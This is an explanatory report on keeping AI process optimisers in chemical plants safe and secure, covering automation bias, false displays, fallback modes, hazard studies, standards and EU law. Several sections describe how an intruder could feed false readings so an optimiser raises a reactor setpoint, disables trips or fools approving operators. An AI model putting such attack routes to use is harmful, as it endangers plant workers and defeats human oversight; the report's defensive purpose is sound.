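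Human approval can become ineffective when operators have too many recommendations to check. An optimiser that makes a recommendation every five minutes produces 144 in a 12-hour shift. If a proper check takes two minutes, the operator spends nearly five hours checking recommendations, almost all of them sound. Few people would keep that up for long. If the optimiser instead combined its changes into one recommendation an hour, the operator could spend ten minutes on each and still have ten hours for other work.

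### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured it in a task designed to resemble control room work. They trained 56 engineering students to find and manage faults in a simulated life-support system. An automated aid gave 42 of the students a diagnosis for each fault, which was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once.

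Eighteen of the 42 students who used the aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students who worked without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. But when the aid was right, almost 100% of its users' diagnoses were correct, compared with 91% for the unaided group.

Eleven of the 18 approved the wrong diagnosis even though they had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis also spent less time on each reading than those who caught it. An independent measurement on the operator's screen is therefore not enough if the operator only glances at it.

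People also check less when checking is harder. The students looked at 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, but completed only 91% of the checks for faults that also required them to adjust the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when this took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier results conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse, and that the effect may depend on the task.

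Experienced operators would probably do better than the students. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. The students' 43% error rate is therefore a poor estimate for plant operators. However, an attacker can choose false readings that look more plausible than an ordinary AI mistake.

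The study closest to chemical plant conditions is *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), in which 47 people handled upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant, about half of them with AI advice. The group with AI advice responded faster and more accurately, but showed signs of understanding the situation less well. Participants with the least industrial experience tended to follow the AI, while more experienced participants preferred the written procedures. If the same is true of real plants, new staff may be the most likely to approve a manipulated recommendation.

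Approving actions instead of carrying them out can also weaken operators' manual skills. One version of Manzey and colleagues' aid carried out the repair once the student approved it. After two hours with this version, students were worse at controlling the system by hand, while those who had carried out the aid's advice themselves had improved. The effect was small, but a plant may use an optimiser for years. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in automation, cites evidence that people rely on automation more when they have less confidence in their own ability. Operators who are out of practice may therefore be less able to take over and may approve recommendations more readily.

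### When the control room displays are false

In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant, acted on false information in an emergency. A relief valve had stuck open, but their instruments indicated that it had closed. According to *Minding the Cyber-Physical Gap*, the operators concluded that the reactor held too much water and shut off the emergency supply that was still cooling it. Nobody had tampered with the instruments, but an attacker could create the same false impression.

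*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study in a nuclear control room simulator, in which an attack raised the pressure in a reactor and froze the pressure readings to hide the change. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaved and realised that something was wrong, but did not suspect an attack. Existing safety procedures were enough to bring the plant to a safe state. After hearing that the cause might be a cyberattack, the operator also began to doubt some of the other information.

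Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, showed two licensed operators normal readings while the simulated reactor was losing coolant. The core had enough cooling in every run, partly because automatic protection also acted. The operators noticed that some readings did not fit and joked about a cyberattack, but they concentrated on their procedures and left the diagnosis for later. The study tested only one crew, so it shows only that such a recovery is possible.

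In a later study, *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023), eight operators faced simulated faults that could have had a technical or a malicious cause. Only three raised a security concern, and only in runs that followed a warning about a possible attack. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen et al., 2018) reports that operators tended to look for evidence that supported their first explanation, and that their procedures could strengthen this tendency. A procedure that lists only equipment faults may therefore make operators less likely to consider manipulation. However, they do not need to identify an attacker to make a plant safe.

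### Readings that restore a real check

A useful independent reading reaches the operator by a route the intruder does not control. For the reactor, it could be a laboratory sample, a vessel gauge that a field operator checks and reports by radio, or coolant flow and temperatures sent over a separate connection. Adams and colleagues point out that nuclear operators already have analogue displays in the control room and local displays around the plant. A plant that removes its old gauges to save on maintenance may lose its best check on a manipulated optimiser.

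*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on an AI less if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The plant could also ask the operator to enter the independent reading, and say whether the reactor should be hotter or cooler, before the screen displays 355 K. This makes a contradictory reading harder to overlook. Explanations from the AI are less dependable because, according to the same paper, they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can also increase it.

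Training should include some wrong recommendations. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, people who had not seen a diagnostic aid fail during training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. A plant can run these exercises on a simulator, where a mistaken approval does no harm.

### Why stopping the plant can also cause harm

Shutting the plant down immediately is sometimes the right response to suspected manipulation, but a shutdown may also be what the attacker wants. The attack in Nystad's pilot study was designed to end in one. If a plant stops at every sign of tampering, an attacker can shut it down by setting off a convincing false alarm, without having to endanger the process.

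Frequent trips also wear out equipment, because metal expands and contracts each time the plant cools and reheats. Suppose the illustrative reactor can tolerate 500 shutdowns, enough for 20 a year over 25 years. If an attacker causes one a week, the reactor will reach that limit in under ten years. Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022), in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security*, add that engineers regard a system that often trips needlessly as unreliable, even if it always fails safe. Staff may be tempted to bypass it, which would make it much easier for the attacker to cause harm.

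Restarting is hazardous in itself. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Safety Digest* cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. The estimate uses data from the early 1990s, but a 2010 study of refineries also found that half of incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives several reasons: staff rarely practise a start-up, often have to do much of it by hand, and may be tired and under pressure to resume production.

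A plant can be dangerous even when it is shut down. In 2002, operators at a chemical works in Mississippi shut down a distillation column and left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside. Steam leaked through closed valves and heated the chemical until, five weeks after the shutdown, the column exploded and injured three workers.

The illustrative reactor has a similar weakness. Suppose operators panic and cut power to the whole unit while the reactor is at 350 K and full of unreacted material. This stops the coolant as well as the feed. If the jacket then removes no heat, the reactor would reach 370 K, the temperature at which it is damaged, in about four minutes, according to the heat balance used earlier. A safe shutdown has to keep the coolant flowing after it stops the feed.

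### Choosing a fallback

Operators have other ways to take control away from a manipulated optimiser. The table shows what each would do if the optimiser had set the reactor to 355 K.

| Fallback | Effect on the 355 K setpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the plant | Ends the operation | Lost production and a hazardous restart |
| Freeze the last setpoint | Keeps 355 K | Preserves the manipulation |
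| Conventional control with a stored setpoint | Replaces it with 350 K | Fails if the thermometer is false or the cooling is already at its limit |
| Manual operation | Operators choose the settings | Needs practised staff and working controls |

Freezing the setpoint avoids a sudden change and is reasonable during a brief loss of communication if the last setpoint was sound. It is a poor choice at 355 K, because the cooling cannot keep up if the reactor holds a lot of unreacted material. The reactor would then reach its 360 K trip in about five and a half minutes, even though the optimiser had stopped sending commands.

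Switching to a stored setpoint of 350 K corrects the problem if operators do it early enough. With the coolant valve fully open, the reactor would return from 352 K to 350 K in about three and a half minutes. From 353 K it would take seven and a half minutes, because there is less spare cooling capacity. Above 353.6 K the reactor would not return, so the operator would have to trip it. The switch to the stored setpoint should therefore include an automatic check on the temperature and the coolant valve, using a sensor separate from the one the optimiser relies on.

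Engineers have to test the stored setpoint against the worst conditions they expect. The reactor's setpoint of 350 K passes this test even when the feed is 15% more concentrated. The stored settings should also include the feed rate, since a manipulated optimiser may have changed that too. The plant needs to keep these settings where the AI cannot edit them and practise switching to them during normal operation.

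Conventional control does not help if an intruder has also compromised the reactor's temperature sensor, and manual operation might then be the only way to keep the reactor running. But at ENEOS, anyone who joined after the AI took over the column's two valves may never have adjusted them by hand. Operators may also find that their controls no longer respond. *Threat actor has access to the network*, an exercise on the website of Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, begins with a control room operator who can no longer change some setpoints. SecurityWeek reports that a 2026 CISA initiative urges critical infrastructure operators to regularly rehearse switching to manual operation.

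### Where safety and security pull in different directions

The people who run the reactor and the people who defend its network may want opposite things during an incident, and often before one. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, list the areas where this is likely, from a system's first requirements to its operation and maintenance, and give the safety and security view of each. They suggest defence in depth, where if one side's method has to take priority, the plant adds another layer of protection to cover the weakness this creates. They had not yet tried this in a case study, but it works well for several conflicts over AI optimisers.

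**Emergency access and authentication.** If an operator has five and a half minutes before a trip, a failed login that takes three of them leaves too little time to act. But an intruder can also use a control that needs no password. Menon and Vidalis describe a related conflict over encryption, which security engineers encourage for sensitive data and safety engineers accept only if its added complexity and delay are justified.

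The plant can resolve most of this conflict by controlling access more tightly for actions that add risk than for those that remove it. A physical switch in the control room could disconnect the AI and select the stored setpoint without a login. Reconnecting the AI, raising a limit or bypassing a trip would need strong authentication and a second person. Someone who got into the control room could misuse the switch, but would only make the plant less efficient. The emergency stop should be a separate button, because an unnecessary shutdown does more harm than disconnecting the AI.

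**Patching and validated software.** Security staff want to install a patch as soon as a vulnerability becomes known, but safety engineers first have to check that the new code hasn't changed how a protective function behaves. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) gives an example using a model pipeline. When the pressure is abnormal, a control centre tells two local controllers to stop a pump and close a valve. If an attacker jams the connection to the centre, the pump's controller stops the pump and sends the command to close the valve directly to the valve's controller. A patch to secure the link between these two controllers accidentally blocks that command, so the valve stays open. Li and Hankin score the patched pipeline as more secure but less safe.

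A plant can patch its optimiser sooner than its safety controller. It can disconnect the optimiser, run at the stored setpoint while staff patch and test the optimiser's computer, and then reconnect it. Patching the safety controller takes more care. Staff can restrict network access to the controller at once, test the patch on an identical spare, and install it at the next planned shutdown. They should then trigger the safety function and check that the valve closes. Until the patch is installed, the plant depends on the network restriction, so waiting is reasonable only if the restriction holds and the delay is not too long.

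**Isolation and remote monitoring.** Ylönen, Tugnoli and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated management of safety and security in Seveso sites*, studied European plants that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Process safety engineers there often wanted live data to intervene promptly in a disturbance, but the connections that carry this data make the control system more vulnerable. A one-way link lets engineers monitor the plant without giving an intruder a route back into the control system.

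Total isolation can cause problems if the control system depends on outside services. Guidance from ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, and its international partners lists shared login directories, clocks and backup services among these dependencies. If the reactor's operator screens check passwords against a server in the head office, cutting the connection could lock the operators out. The guidance recommends isolating a plant in stages, from cutting remote workers' access to complete separation, and testing all the vital systems together. During long isolation, software misses its updates and staff rely more on USB sticks, which can carry malware.

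**Retraining and controlled change.** CISA and its partners warn that models of an industrial process can drift over time. Retraining could correct an outdated estimate of the reactor's cooling capacity, for example, but engineers would not yet have tested the new model, and the data used to retrain it might be false.

The plant can collect data continuously but release new models only on a fixed schedule. Each new model would first run alongside the current one without controlling anything, so that engineers could investigate large differences between their recommendations. The limits on the AI's actions should stay outside the model, so that retraining cannot loosen them. If the plant discovers a dangerous error between releases, it should correct the limits or disconnect the optimiser instead of rushing out a new model. Menon and Vidalis note that safety engineers treat even a change to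 a list of permitted actions as a software change. A retrained model that needs a new permission should therefore go through the same review as any other modification to the plant.

### Disconnecting and reconnecting the AI

Any operator on shift should be able to disconnect the AI without asking permission or proving that an attack is under way. Disconnecting it usually means losing some efficiency, so the plant can act on much weaker evidence than it would need for a shutdown. It would be enough that a laboratory sample disagrees with the analyser, or that a setpoint in the controller differs from the one in the optimiser's log. ASD's ACSC recommends setting the triggers for each stage of isolation in advance, and a plant can do the same for its optimiser. Operators then don't have to decide whether a fault is malicious, a possibility that the nuclear studies suggest they rarely consider.

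How quickly staff can respond depends on rehearsal. In a 2017 exercise that the Pulitzer Center describes, staff from three Swedish nuclear plants took a couple of hours to disconnect a hijacked controller in a simulated power station and coordinate its repair. The illustrative reactor could reach its trip point in less than a twentieth of that time.

Security staff may see evidence that operators cannot, such as a login from an unknown computer. They should call the control room before cutting the connection, because pulling the optimiser's cable might leave the reactor held at 355 K. Menon and Vidalis point out that isolating one part of a system does not necessarily leave the whole system in a safe state. Before security staff disconnect the optimiser, the operator should select the stored setpoint and confirm that the temperature is falling. The two groups may also disagree about when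 to act, since investigators sometimes let an attack continue to learn more about it. If the plant removes the AI's write access but leaves its computer running on an isolated network, investigators can study the attack without putting the process at risk.

Reconnection needs stronger evidence than disconnection, because a mistake puts the intruder back in control. Before it restores write access, the plant should verify that:

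1. investigators know how the intruder got in, and staff have closed that route;
2. the model, objective and constraints match protected copies made before the tampering;
3. the analyser and thermometers agree with independent measurements;
4. the trip settings are correct, no bypass remains in place, and the safety functions have passed a test;
5. the stored setpoint and the disconnect switch still work.

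If the plant has stopped, staff also have to check the equipment itself. AIChE's *Process upsets require focus* warns that an emergency shutdown may leave valves in different positions from a normal one, and says a plant needs an operational readiness review after any shutdown. CSB describes how Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia in 2008 without proper checks after replacing its control system. The company had not applied its usual pre-start-up safety review to the new system or tested and calibrated the equipment, and operators had too little training on the new controls. A runaway reaction blew up a vessel and killed two people.

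The AI should return to service only if operations, process safety and security staff all agree, since no one group can judge all five conditions. At first it should only give advice, while operators compare its recommendations with independent readings. If investigators never find out how the intruder got in, the optimiser should not regain write access.

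## Finding and assessing hazards that an attacker can cause

The examples so far each began with a known weakness, such as a false analyser reading or a bypassed trip, but engineers at a real plant have to find the weaknesses themselves. Most process plants already have a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and many follow it with a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Both are good starting points, but engineers developed them for accidents, and some of their assumptions fail when someone causes a failure on purpose.

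### The ordinary hazard study

In a HAZOP, a team of process engineers, operators and maintenance staff divides the plant's drawings into sections and goes through them one at a time. The team combines guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse" with quantities such as temperature and flow to get deviations to discuss, for example "more temperature" or "no flow". For each deviation, the team records its possible causes, what would happen if nothing stopped it, and which safeguards the plant has.

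For the illustrative reactor, the entry for "more temperature" might list a failed coolant pump as the cause and a burst vessel as the result. The safeguards are an alarm, which an operator must act on, and the high-temperature trip.

LOPA puts numbers on the most serious entries. The team estimates how often the cause occurs and multiplies this by the chance that each protection layer fails. Suppose the coolant pump fails once a year, the operator responds too late one time in ten, and the trip has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01:

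1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

If the company tolerates one such accident in 1,000 years, the analysis ends there, although many companies would set a stricter limit for an explosion that could kill people. If the result is above the company's limit, the team has to improve a layer or add one.

### What changes when the cause is deliberate

The pump's failure rate can come from maintenance records, but there are no such records for manipulated optimisers. An estimate based on worldwide attacks depends heavily on the assumed number of industrial sites. Waterfall counted 57 attacks with physical effects in 2025, which works out to one attack per site about every 1,750 years if there are 100,000 sites, or every 17,500 years if there are a million. The count also leaves out attacks that stayed secret. Even a correct average would be of little use to a plant that someone has already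 chosen as a target.

Even without frequencies, a plant can rank its catastrophic scenarios by how many people they could kill and how many separate things an attacker would have to reach. An explosion that an attacker could cause with one stolen login deserves attention before one that also requires a visit to the site. The ranking helps answer managers who may reasonably object that, without frequencies, every such scenario looks equally urgent and security spending has no natural limit. It is cruder than a ranking based on frequencies, but engineers can defend each step of it.

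HAZOP teams also usually consider one cause at a time, because unrelated random faults rarely coincide. If two faults each happen once in ten years and last a day, they overlap about once in 18,000 years, but an intruder can cause both in the same minute. In the illustrative reactor, a setpoint of 353 K and a 15% more concentrated feed would appear in different entries, and the team might judge each one safe, although together they make the reactor unstable without active control. StJohn-Green and Wetherill give the example of an attacker who makes pumps set up oscillations while the sensors misread.

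The multiplication in LOPA is also invalid if the intruder first silences the alarm and reprograms the trip, because the 0.1 and 0.01 no longer apply.

StJohn-Green and Wetherill therefore do not think it is enough to take a finished hazard study and check that an attacker cannot trigger the causes in it. The team also has to reconsider conditions that it once dismissed as not credible. It will have less information than usual, because vendors often keep a software flaw secret until they have a fix, whereas engineers share the lessons of accidents fairly openly. An attack also does not have to be aimed at the process to affect it, since ransomware meant for office computers can reach a control system.

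### A security review of the HAZOP

A security review, often called a security PHA review (PHA stands for process hazard analysis), reuses the work the HAZOP team has already done:

1. List the causes and safeguards for each scenario with a serious result.
2. Mark every cause that someone could bring about through the network.
3. Mark every safeguard that someone could disable or deceive through the network.
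4. Find the scenarios in which a cause and every safeguard have a mark.
5. Add a safeguard that the network cannot reach, and check that it is strong enough by itself.

Suppose one engineering workstation can program both the illustrative reactor's basic control system and its safety instrumented system (SIS). The feed pump also has a float switch that directly cuts power to the pump when the vessel is too full.

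| Scenario | Worst result | Cause reachable? | Reachable safeguards | Safeguards out of reach | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser raises the setpoint to 355 K with plenty of unreacted material present | Vessel bursts | Yes | Alarm, high-temperature trip | None | Add a relief valve |
| Deposits block the coolant pipe | Vessel bursts | No | Alarm, high-temperature trip | None | Rely on the ordinary analysis for this cause |
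| Outlet valve closes while the feed continues | Vessel overfills | Yes | High-level trip | Float switch | Test the switch regularly |
| Optimiser lowers the setpoint and the product misses its specification | Spoiled batch | Yes | Quality alarm | None | Restrict network access and accept the remaining risk |

In the ordinary analysis, the overheating scenario had two safeguards and an acceptable accident rate. The review shows that one intruder at the workstation could defeat both. A better sensor or a second trip on the same controller would reduce the calculated rate but would not protect against this attack. If no practical relief valve is large enough for the worst combination of setpoints, the plant needs a different safeguard, such as a hard-wired switch that stops the feed early.

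The result depends on how honestly the team marks what an attacker can reach. A safety controller with no live connection is still reachable if a contractor's laptop can change its program. Help Net Security reports that 24% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey named removable media as an entry point, up from 15% a year earlier. The category includes USB drives, engineering laptops and the media on which vendors supply patches. The share naming supply chain compromise rose from 21% to 30%.

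Safeguards that rely on people need the same scrutiny. One in five respondents had encountered attempts to deceive site staff with the help of deepfakes. At many plants, staff approve field changes by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice, which an attacker may now be able to clone. If a safeguard depends on a field operator reading out a gauge by radio, the control room could call back on a known channel before relying on the figure.

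Network monitoring should not count as a safeguard beyond an attacker's reach. Only 18% of survey respondents were very confident that their security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. Monitoring may provide an early warning, but the reactor still needs a safeguard that works without one.

The review can cover only what the HAZOP contains. For the deviation "less temperature", a team might have written "lower yield, no hazard". The review would then miss a manipulated optimiser that holds the reactor at 345 K while unreacted material builds up, even though that material could later feed a faster runaway reaction.

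### STPA-Sec and consequence-driven engineering

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better at finding this kind of hazard. It focuses on how the system is controlled rather than on broken parts. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, then draws every controller, human or software, with the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. For each command, the team asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, mistime it, stop it too soon or continue it too long. With STPA-Sec, a security extension, the team also considers how someone could deliberately cause these situations.

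For example, the optimiser's command to raise the temperature is unsafe when the reactor has too little spare cooling, so the team looks for reasons why the optimiser might still issue it. The diagram shows that the optimiser gets the conversion only from the analyser, so the team considers a false analyser reading without having to assume that a component has failed. The command to lower the temperature is unsafe if the feed continues at the same rate, which leads the team to the build-up at 345 K.

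A drawback of STPA-Sec is the long list of questions it produces. An optimiser with ten setpoints gives at least 40, four for each command, before the team considers different states of the plant. The answers also depend on the diagram, so if the team leaves out the maintenance agent that can postpone proof tests, STPA-Sec will not reveal that an attacker could cause a hazard through it.

Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, begins with a few results that the organisation could not tolerate. The team maps the equipment, people and information involved, works out how an attacker could cause each result, and looks for an engineering change that would prevent it. For the reactor, the team would start from a burst vessel. It might decide to feed the reactant more slowly so that the vessel never holds enough unreacted material to burst it. If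 the feed pipe were too narrow for a faster flow, an intruder could not undo this change through software.

This approach suits rare disasters but may overlook lesser harm. A wall that corrodes in 14 years instead of 20 would probably not be on the list, although a leak from it could still injure someone.

StJohn-Green and Wetherill think the strength of system-theoretic methods is that they help engineers build better systems in the first place. They argue that plants also need a bottom-up method to deal with particular vulnerabilities as they are discovered. Security engineers can also draw an attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that could lead to it. It is the security equivalent of the fault tree that safety engineers use for accidents, but nobody can show that an attack tree is complete, because it contains only the attacks its makers thought of.

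The evidence for all these methods comes mostly from case studies, which show what a method found but not what it missed. To compare the methods properly, researchers would have to give several teams the same plant and count the hazards each team overlooked. Without such a trial, the work each method takes is a sensible guide. A plant can apply the security review to every serious HAZOP entry, because most of the work is already done. It can then use STPA-Sec on the optimiser and its sensors, and save the consequence-driven method for the one or two events that could kill many people.

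### How the standards divide the work

IEC 61511 covers a safety instrumented system (SIS) from the hazard study to decommissioning. It requires a security risk assessment of the SIS and a design that can withstand the risks identified, but does not specify a method.

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, supplies much of that method. The plant owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and calls the connections between them conduits. Each zone has a target security level, which depends on the attacker it must resist. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, while level 4 covers attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. Separate parts of the series set requirements for plant owners, service companies and product manufacturers.

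A security level and a safety integrity level (SIL) measure different things. A SIL 2 function can have reliable valves and regular proof tests, yet run on a controller that still has its default password.

Two technical reports connect the safety and security standards. TR84.00.09, from the automation society ISA, follows the IEC 61511 life cycle and adds security tasks at each stage. IEC TR 63069 gives principles for using IEC 62443 with IEC 61508, the general safety standard. Under these principles, security measures should protect safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two should work together. Both reports are guidance, so a plant can meet the standards without following either one.

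When security and safety are handled separately, the two teams can both do their work correctly without anyone being responsible for stopping a manipulated AI optimiser's command. Suppose the optimiser sends a setpoint of 355 K from an approved computer, with a valid login, over a permitted conduit. The security team sees legitimate traffic, while the safety team sees a possible demand on the high-temperature trip, which its calculation already includes. Someone therefore needs explicit responsibility for the setpoints the optimiser is allowed to send, with help from both teams.

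In 2019, StJohn-Green and Wetherill found that IEC 62443 and the main US and UK security frameworks suited operational technology (OT) but did not explain how to combine security with safety requirements. The nuclear standard IEC 62859 went further by listing examples of conflicts between the two. But StJohn-Green and Wetherill warned that readers might take it to mean that security work should start only after engineers have settled the safety design, by which time removing a risky connection is expensive.

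### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US, published the most detailed official guidance so far on AI in OT. Its first practical question is whether the plant needs AI or an established technology would do. This is worth asking about an optimiser, since a conventional controller and a fixed table of rules kept Alhazmi's simulated plant within its limits as well as the language model did.

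CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. They warn that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Where AI is updating control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to determine when a person must intervene. The advice does not rule out direct control of the kind that ENEOS and Aramco use. For a process that needs a decision every five minutes, requiring approval when a setpoint crosses a threshold makes more sense than requiring it for every small move.

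Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example if the AI's performance or safety becomes unacceptable. The guidance gives no numbers, since the right ones depend on the process. For the illustrative reactor, the plant might switch to its stored setpoint if the analyser and the laboratory differ by more than 1 percentage point, or if the coolant reaches 90% of maximum capacity. The false analyser reads 3 points low, so the laboratory comparison would trigger the switch even though the optimiser appeared to be performing perfectly.

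The agencies advise plants to send data out without giving the AI lasting access back in. This advice also covers transfers to the business network, which should be one-way and pass through a storage area that the plant audits. In the SANS survey, most of the AI deployments that can write to the controls do so through the cloud, against this advice. A plant that wants the AI to write directly to the controls, but wants data to flow only outward, would have to run the optimiser on site, which may require a smaller model or more local computing equipment.

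The agencies also warn that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. Owners should add these failure states, and the procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI, to their safety and incident response processes. In a HAZOP, the reactor team could add entries such as "optimiser stops and leaves the last setpoint in place", "optimiser responds too late" and "optimiser receives a false conversion reading". An ordinary network failure could cause the first two, but the third requires an attacker or a faulty instrument.

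CISA and its partners find that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. They point owners to three documents by ETSI, a European standards body, on securing AI, but advise them to check whether such standards apply to their own plants. The guidance is voluntary. It may be most useful in contracts, since it encourages owners to demand details of any AI built into a vendor's equipment, the means to switch it off, and a warning if the vendor learns that the AI can give improper advice.

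### What evidence a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because someone may manipulate the optimiser, the argument should show that the plant remains safe even when the optimiser gives bad instructions. Good performance in normal operation is very weak evidence of this.

The plant first needs a list of every setpoint the AI can write, with the full route of each command through the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor's equipment. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checking AI setpoints against equipment specifications, just as control systems already check operators' entries. He would also flag values outside the normal operating range and require a person to approve safety-related changes. A written policy is weak evidence that such limits work, so engineers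 should log in to a test system with the AI's own account, try to send a valve command, a setpoint of 360 K and a new trip point, and record each refusal.

Engineers next test the optimiser and its limits with manipulated inputs. Suppose the illustrative optimiser reads six measurements, and engineers simulate four kinds of falsification for each: too low, too high, frozen and slowly drifting. This gives 24 tests of single measurements, 240 of pairs and 1,280 of groups of three. With the normal feed, the optimiser and its limits might pass a test if the true reactor temperature never exceeds 353.6 K, where the cooling reaches its maximum, whatever the operators' screen shows. At a minute each, all 1,544 simulations would take about 26 hours.

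Fixed tests can still miss the worst case, because an attacker can choose the size and timing of each false reading. Engineers should also use a program that searches for harmful combinations, as the attackers did in the experiments by Fan and colleagues. CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to more realistic systems that include real controllers, before trying the AI in production. The later tests matter because a simulation may leave out network delays or exactly how a controller behaves when it rejects a command.

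The results apply only to the model that engineers tested. For every retrained version, the safety case needs a record of the training data, the people who approved it, and any change to the AI's permissions. Engineers also have to repeat the manipulated-input tests, which is practical if a full set takes about a day. A plant that retrains its optimiser every night could not repeat them each time, and would have to rely almost entirely on limits outside the model.

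Logs show whether the plant still matches the safety case. CISA and its partners advise owners to record the AI's inputs and outputs and to give the AI a separate identity from users and other machines. If the optimiser and the operators share an account, an investigator cannot tell which of them raised a setpoint. The log should also contain the model version, the limits in force and every rejected action. Staff could check that the log is complete by picking a setpoint change from the previous month and trying to reconstruct why it happened.

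Finally, the safety case should list what would make it invalid. A new write permission, a newly discovered flaw in the controller or an unexpected series of trips would each be a reason to review it. Someone who did not build the optimiser should watch for these changes, because a team that has spent a year assembling evidence of safety may be slow to notice contrary evidence.

### Legal duties and their dates

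The main US technical guide to OT security is being revised. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a notice of 21 September, announced the first public draft of revision 4, with comments open until 30 November. The draft covers more industries and expands the guidance on keeping track of equipment and monitoring networks. It also applies zero trust, the principle that users and devices should not be given access just because they are inside a network.

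In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning in OT, but AI is not among the main changes that NIST listed in September. NIST may cover more of this topic in a separate risk profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems, which *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines. Revision 3 of the OT guide, which NIST published in September 2023, remains the latest final version. These documents are guidance, although a contract or regulator may require a plant to follow them.

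Three European Union laws may affect an optimiser. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers the security of hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks.

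| EU law | Position in December 2026 | Next dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Applies in part | 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| Machinery Regulation | Adopted, but its main duties do not yet apply | 20 January 2027 for the main duties; 2 August 2028 at the latest for added AI requirements |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027 for the remaining duties |

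The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. AI that forms part of a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The July amendment defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed or malfunctioned. According to a recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, AI intended solely for performance optimisation has no safety function.

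An optimiser that can overheat a reactor seems to be a safety component, because the definition includes components whose malfunction is dangerous. A vendor could still use the recital to argue that it is not. In the false analyser example, the vendor might also deny that the optimiser malfunctioned, because it calculated correctly from a false reading. Courts have not yet had to settle this because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

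If the optimiser is high-risk, the provider has to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Meeting these duties produces much of the evidence that a good safety case needs. Annex III separately covers AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a utility may face the rules eight months before a chemical plant does.

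The amendment also puts AI in machinery on a different regulatory route from AI in pressure equipment. For machinery, the European Commission has to write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's into the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, says manufacturers should therefore not, in principle, need separate assessments under the two laws. Pressure equipment remains on the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. A pressurised reactor with a motor-driven stirrer could fall under both routes.

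A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Plants may therefore run older optimisers that the rules don't cover for years. Manufacturers that follow official European standards will be presumed to comply, but few of these standards are ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

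A plant that uses an AI optimiser must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate it, whatever the optimiser's risk class. The law does not require any particular level of knowledge. Training operators to recognise a manipulated recommendation would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software. If a machine changes its own settings or rules, including while it learns, the changes must not lead to a hazardous situation.

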